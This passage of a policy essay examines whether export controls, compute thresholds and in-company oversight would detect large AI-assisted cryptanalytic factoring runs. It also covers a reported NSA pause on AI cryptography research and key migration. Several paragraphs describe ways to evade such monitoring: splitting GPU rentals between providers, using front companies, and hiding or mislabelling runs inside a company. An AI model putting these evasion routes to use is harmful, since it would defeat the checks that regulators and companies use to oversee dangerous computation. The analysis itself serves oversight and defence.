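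The controls could do more against a poorer state. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan, and most of them probably have few advanced GPUs at home. Such a state would have to smuggle GPUs or rent them. A thousand GPUs is less than 1% of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, and the servers would fit in a few shipping containers. Renting is even simpler, since the November rule allows 760 H100s at one data centre, and a state could rent another 760 from an unconnected provider. Nine tenths of the work in Lu's factorisation could have been split between sites. The state would still need a willing provider, and other sanctions forbid many companies from doing business with Iran or North Korea, so it would probably use a front company in a third country.

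BIS can't fix this just by lowering the limit. If the limit were 76 H100s, the 30 GPU-year run would still take only five months at a single site, and many more ordinary businesses would need licences. The limit makes more sense for AI. A cluster of 24,000 B300s, the size that AI companies now rent, has at least 960 million TPP, which is 80 times the limit. The company renting it also needs all those chips in one place for months, so it couldn't split the order between small providers.

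## Would compute monitoring notice a large cryptanalytic run?

The rules that track AI by the computing it uses would have missed Weis's factorisation of RSA-896. The run took at most about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. It also didn't train an AI model, and both thresholds count only computing used for that. A run to break a 1,024-bit key would exceed the EU's threshold but would still fall outside the rules. In 2026 the US government learned from AI companies themselves how far they had got with cryptanalysis (codebreaking).

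### What the thresholds count

Lawmakers use compute thresholds as a stand-in for an AI model's abilities because a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts towards it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Training a general-purpose AI model | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Training and later modifying a foundation model | In force |
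| US Executive Order 14110, for models | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Training an AI model | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, for clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Peak speed of closely linked machines in one data centre, for AI training | Revoked in January 2025 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also put a model in this category if training it took fewer operations.

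The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit assessment. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review, and the threshold stayed at 10²⁵. When the Commission proposed the changes, CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, called that number "outdated" (Euronews, 2025). By May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 30 models above the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

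California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send reports on their models' risks to the state.

President Biden's 2023 order also required companies to report the location and computing power of very large clusters, even before anyone had trained a model on them. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU, the threshold was 100,000 GPUs. Weis used at most 2,048, about 2% of that. If those GPUs were part of a cluster above the threshold, the government would have known that the cluster existed but not what ran on it. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could do the 900 GPU-years of work for a 1,024-bit key in a little over three days.

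### Testing the thresholds on factoring

The next table converts GPU-years into operations, assuming that each GPU constantly performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The last row uses the higher estimate for a 1,024-bit key that the Hacker News commenter attributed to Weis.

| Computation | GPU-years | Operations, at most | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
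|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 | 13.5 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 4% | 0.4% |
| RSA-896 | 30 | 9.5 × 10²³ | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1,024-bit key | 900 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 times | 28% |
| 1,024-bit key, higher estimate | 2,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 times | 63% |

The real totals are probably much lower, because GPUs spend much of their sieving time waiting for memory. But the result also depends on which operations a regulator counts. A B200 can do 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At that rate, factoring RSA-896 would still take less than half the EU's threshold, while 900 GPU-years would total 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed California's.

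The EU and California compute thresholds apply to training models, so they wouldn't cover factoring a number. The EU's threshold would also exclude most of the work because it counts only floating-point operations, and sieving mostly adds integers. California's threshold counts both integer and floating-point operations.

Training thresholds are also easier to enforce than a threshold for factoring would be. All the computing in a training run goes into one model, which the developer usually wants to sell, so a regulator can ask how the developer made it. A factoring run produces two short numbers, which the attacker may never show to anyone.

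Attacks that use a better method can need far less computing. DeepMind's signature forgery took 391 core-years. Even at a generous 10¹¹ operations per second per core, that is about 10²¹ operations, or one eight-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The attack on HAWK took about 60 hours of one researcher's work with Claude. The training thresholds can apply to Claude itself, but not to the computing a finished model uses when someone asks it to look for a weakness.

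### What a lower or wider threshold would catch

Suppose a government counted all computing, whatever its purpose, and set the limit just low enough to catch a run like Weis's. Many other users would reach it. These times are rough, because they come from peak speeds in different kinds of arithmetic:

| Machines | Time to match the RSA-896 run |
|---|---|
| 30 rented H100s | One year |
| Folding@home at its peak in 2020 | 11 days |
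| The Perlmutter supercomputer's 7,000 A100s | 5 days |
| The Isambard-AI supercomputer's 5,448 GPUs | 2 days |
| All AI chips at work at the end of 2025 (16 million H100 equivalents) | One minute |

A company that rented 30 H100s all year to run a chatbot would have to report itself. Durant's search for a record prime would probably have required a report too. A regulator would receive a huge number of reports about ordinary business and science, and would have to find the codebreaking among them.

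A limit aimed at 1,024-bit keys would be more practical. An attack would take 7.9 million GPU-hours, or $24 million at Silicon Data's price for an H100, and few laboratories rent that much computing time. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a warning set at 5 million GPU-hours would alert a provider that hosted the whole run, but the attacker could avoid it by splitting the sieving between two providers.

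A government could instead require a report from anyone who tries to factor an RSA number above a certain length, regardless of how much computing the attempt takes. Most reports would come from people like McPherrin and the Paderborn mathematicians, who publish their results anyway. A provider that can't see its customers' programs couldn't tell who had failed to report.

### What reaches inside a company

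Checks on cloud customers would not have detected the RSA-896 computation, because Weis was an employee using machines Anthropic already had. It drew at most three megawatts of extra power on average, too little to stand out at a large data centre.

Whether such a run goes ahead therefore depends mainly on the company's own managers. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced one control that does cover cryptanalysis. They are strengthening safeguards on both their internal models and the ones they sell, so that the models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This might not prevent another run like Weis's, because the number field sieve is an old attack, and an engineer who already has working software can start it again without asking a model for help.

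SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency-services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed causes. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If an employee used a model to write factoring software and then supervised the run, the run would not fit that definition, even if the key being factored belonged to a bank.

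The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes a little closer to covering cryptanalysis, because it includes cyberattacks among the risks that developers should assess. A developer that follows it might test whether a new model can find weaknesses in encryption. The Commission would learn something about the model's skill from that test, but not whether someone in the company had spent a month breaking a key.

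Outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

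These evaluators study the abilities and behaviour of AI models, so a factoring program is outside their usual work. Someone with an employee's access might well hear about a run on 2,000 GPUs, especially if the person in charge talked about it, but this is much less reliable than having a duty to look for such runs.

A company could record every large job, with its purpose and the name of whoever approved it, and let an outsider inspect the record. Larger jobs would be easier to inspect because the company could run fewer of them. Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100 equivalents could do about 40,000 computations the size of RSA-896 in a year, or more than 100 a day, but only about 1,300 that took 900 GPU-years each. An inspector could realistically ask about each of those 1,300, though an employee who wanted to hide a run could still split up the sieving or describe it as something else.

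### The pause on cryptography research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the US government's involvement in late 2026 to conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

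The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to the New York Times account summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). A Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds that Google nearly halted its research in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

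All these accounts depend on anonymous sources. Reuters' sources say that all three companies paused, but VandeHei is unsure whether they all did. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't mention a pause. The request very probably happened, since three news organisations describe it, but its exact terms are uncertain. The request didn't cover everyone who works on factoring. Lu, whose employer is not among the companies named, factored RSA-270 in November.

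On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and mentioned discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected the reactions. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, urged everyone to switch "as soon as possible". British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

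Reuters' sources say the NSA has shown AI companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at important findings, and limit what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

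Unlike compute monitoring, a rule about clearances or a first look would apply to the people and their results, so it could cover a 60-hour project as easily as a run on thousands of GPUs. It would also depend on the companies to report honestly. VandeHei writes that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes delays them. If so, the agency has some independent knowledge of what the models can do, but it still wouldn't see every program that a company's staff run.

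Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues against slowing the research, which she distinguishes from being cautious about publishing a discovery (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She welcomes closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks defenders may need time before a dangerous result becomes public. But she argues that people trust today's encryption because researchers have spent decades trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

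Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Foreign cryptographers at American companies might also lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

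The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' results and use them to break encryption. If a company pauses before finishing an attack, there is less to steal, and defenders gain time to replace whatever is weak. The pause helps only if defenders use that time and no rival is about to find the same weakness. Outsiders can't judge either condition well without knowing what the weakness is. A short delay in publishing seems easier to justify than a long halt in research, because defenders also need to know how much worse the attack could become.

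The cost of computing may still be protecting the affected systems. US agencies wrote that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests that this could describe a barely practical attack that few organisations can afford to run. That would fit the companies' belief that they could break encryption with enough computing. A government would then have good reason to watch for the large run needed to break the encryption. But the organisations most able to pay for that run have their own GPUs, so customer checks are least useful for detecting them, and some are in countries where the NSA can't ask for a pause.

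### Replacing the keys

By the estimates used earlier, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one. Replacing the shorter key with the longer one therefore protects its owner against anyone who uses the number field sieve, whether they rent GPUs, own them or borrow them from an employer. Each signature then takes up to about eight times as much computing, which a modern server can easily manage.

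Weak keys are also much easier to find than secret factoring runs, because anyone who downloads a public key can see how long it is. In 2012, researchers collected 11 million keys by scanning the internet. A government could do the same, list the remaining 1,024-bit keys and write to their owners. It would miss keys on private networks. Some old devices can't use longer keys, so their owners would have to replace them.

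Longer RSA keys may not be enough if someone finds a better way to break them. The NSA advises adopting the post-quantum standards ML-KEM, which protects the exchange of secret keys, and ML-DSA, which protects signatures. Valsorda explains that the NSA also accepts a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method, because so much software already supports it. If an organisation can't yet replace the signing keys at the root of its system, the NSA recommends RSA keys of about 3,072 bits or a 384-bit elliptic curve (a different kind of public-key system that uses shorter keys).

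Valsorda concludes from this advice that someone has probably broken or greatly weakened the very common 256-bit elliptic curves. The NSA tells operators to look for algorithms that are not on its approved lists, which would include those curves, and it doesn't single out RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for 384-bit curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same advice would make sense without a new attack. Both writers want organisations to move quickly, and an organisation that adopts the new standards doesn't need to know which of them is right.

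The change will take years in some places. Hurst points out that military and intelligence systems may run for decades. Encryption is easier to change, because two computers can start using a new method as soon as both support it. Signatures take longer, because a system that still accepts one old, weak key remains open to forgery. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the NSA published its advice a month before a 1 January deadline in its own plan for national security systems.

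Coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a weakness tells those who can fix it before publishing the details, can give owners time to make these changes. How long to wait depends on whether anyone uses the affected system. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described the attack on HAWK and one on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES, because neither affected a system in use. For the weaknesses announced in December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government and kept their methods secret.

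This depends on the finder's good will. A hostile government that discovered the same weakness would keep it secret and use it. But if an honest researcher also reports it and the owners respond, the hostile government loses its advantage without anyone detecting what it was doing. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that because the world is already moving to new algorithms, there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding flaws in them, provided it doesn't break them all.

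New keys can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. For recorded messages encrypted with a 1,024-bit key, the main obstacle to reading them is still the cost of GPU time.
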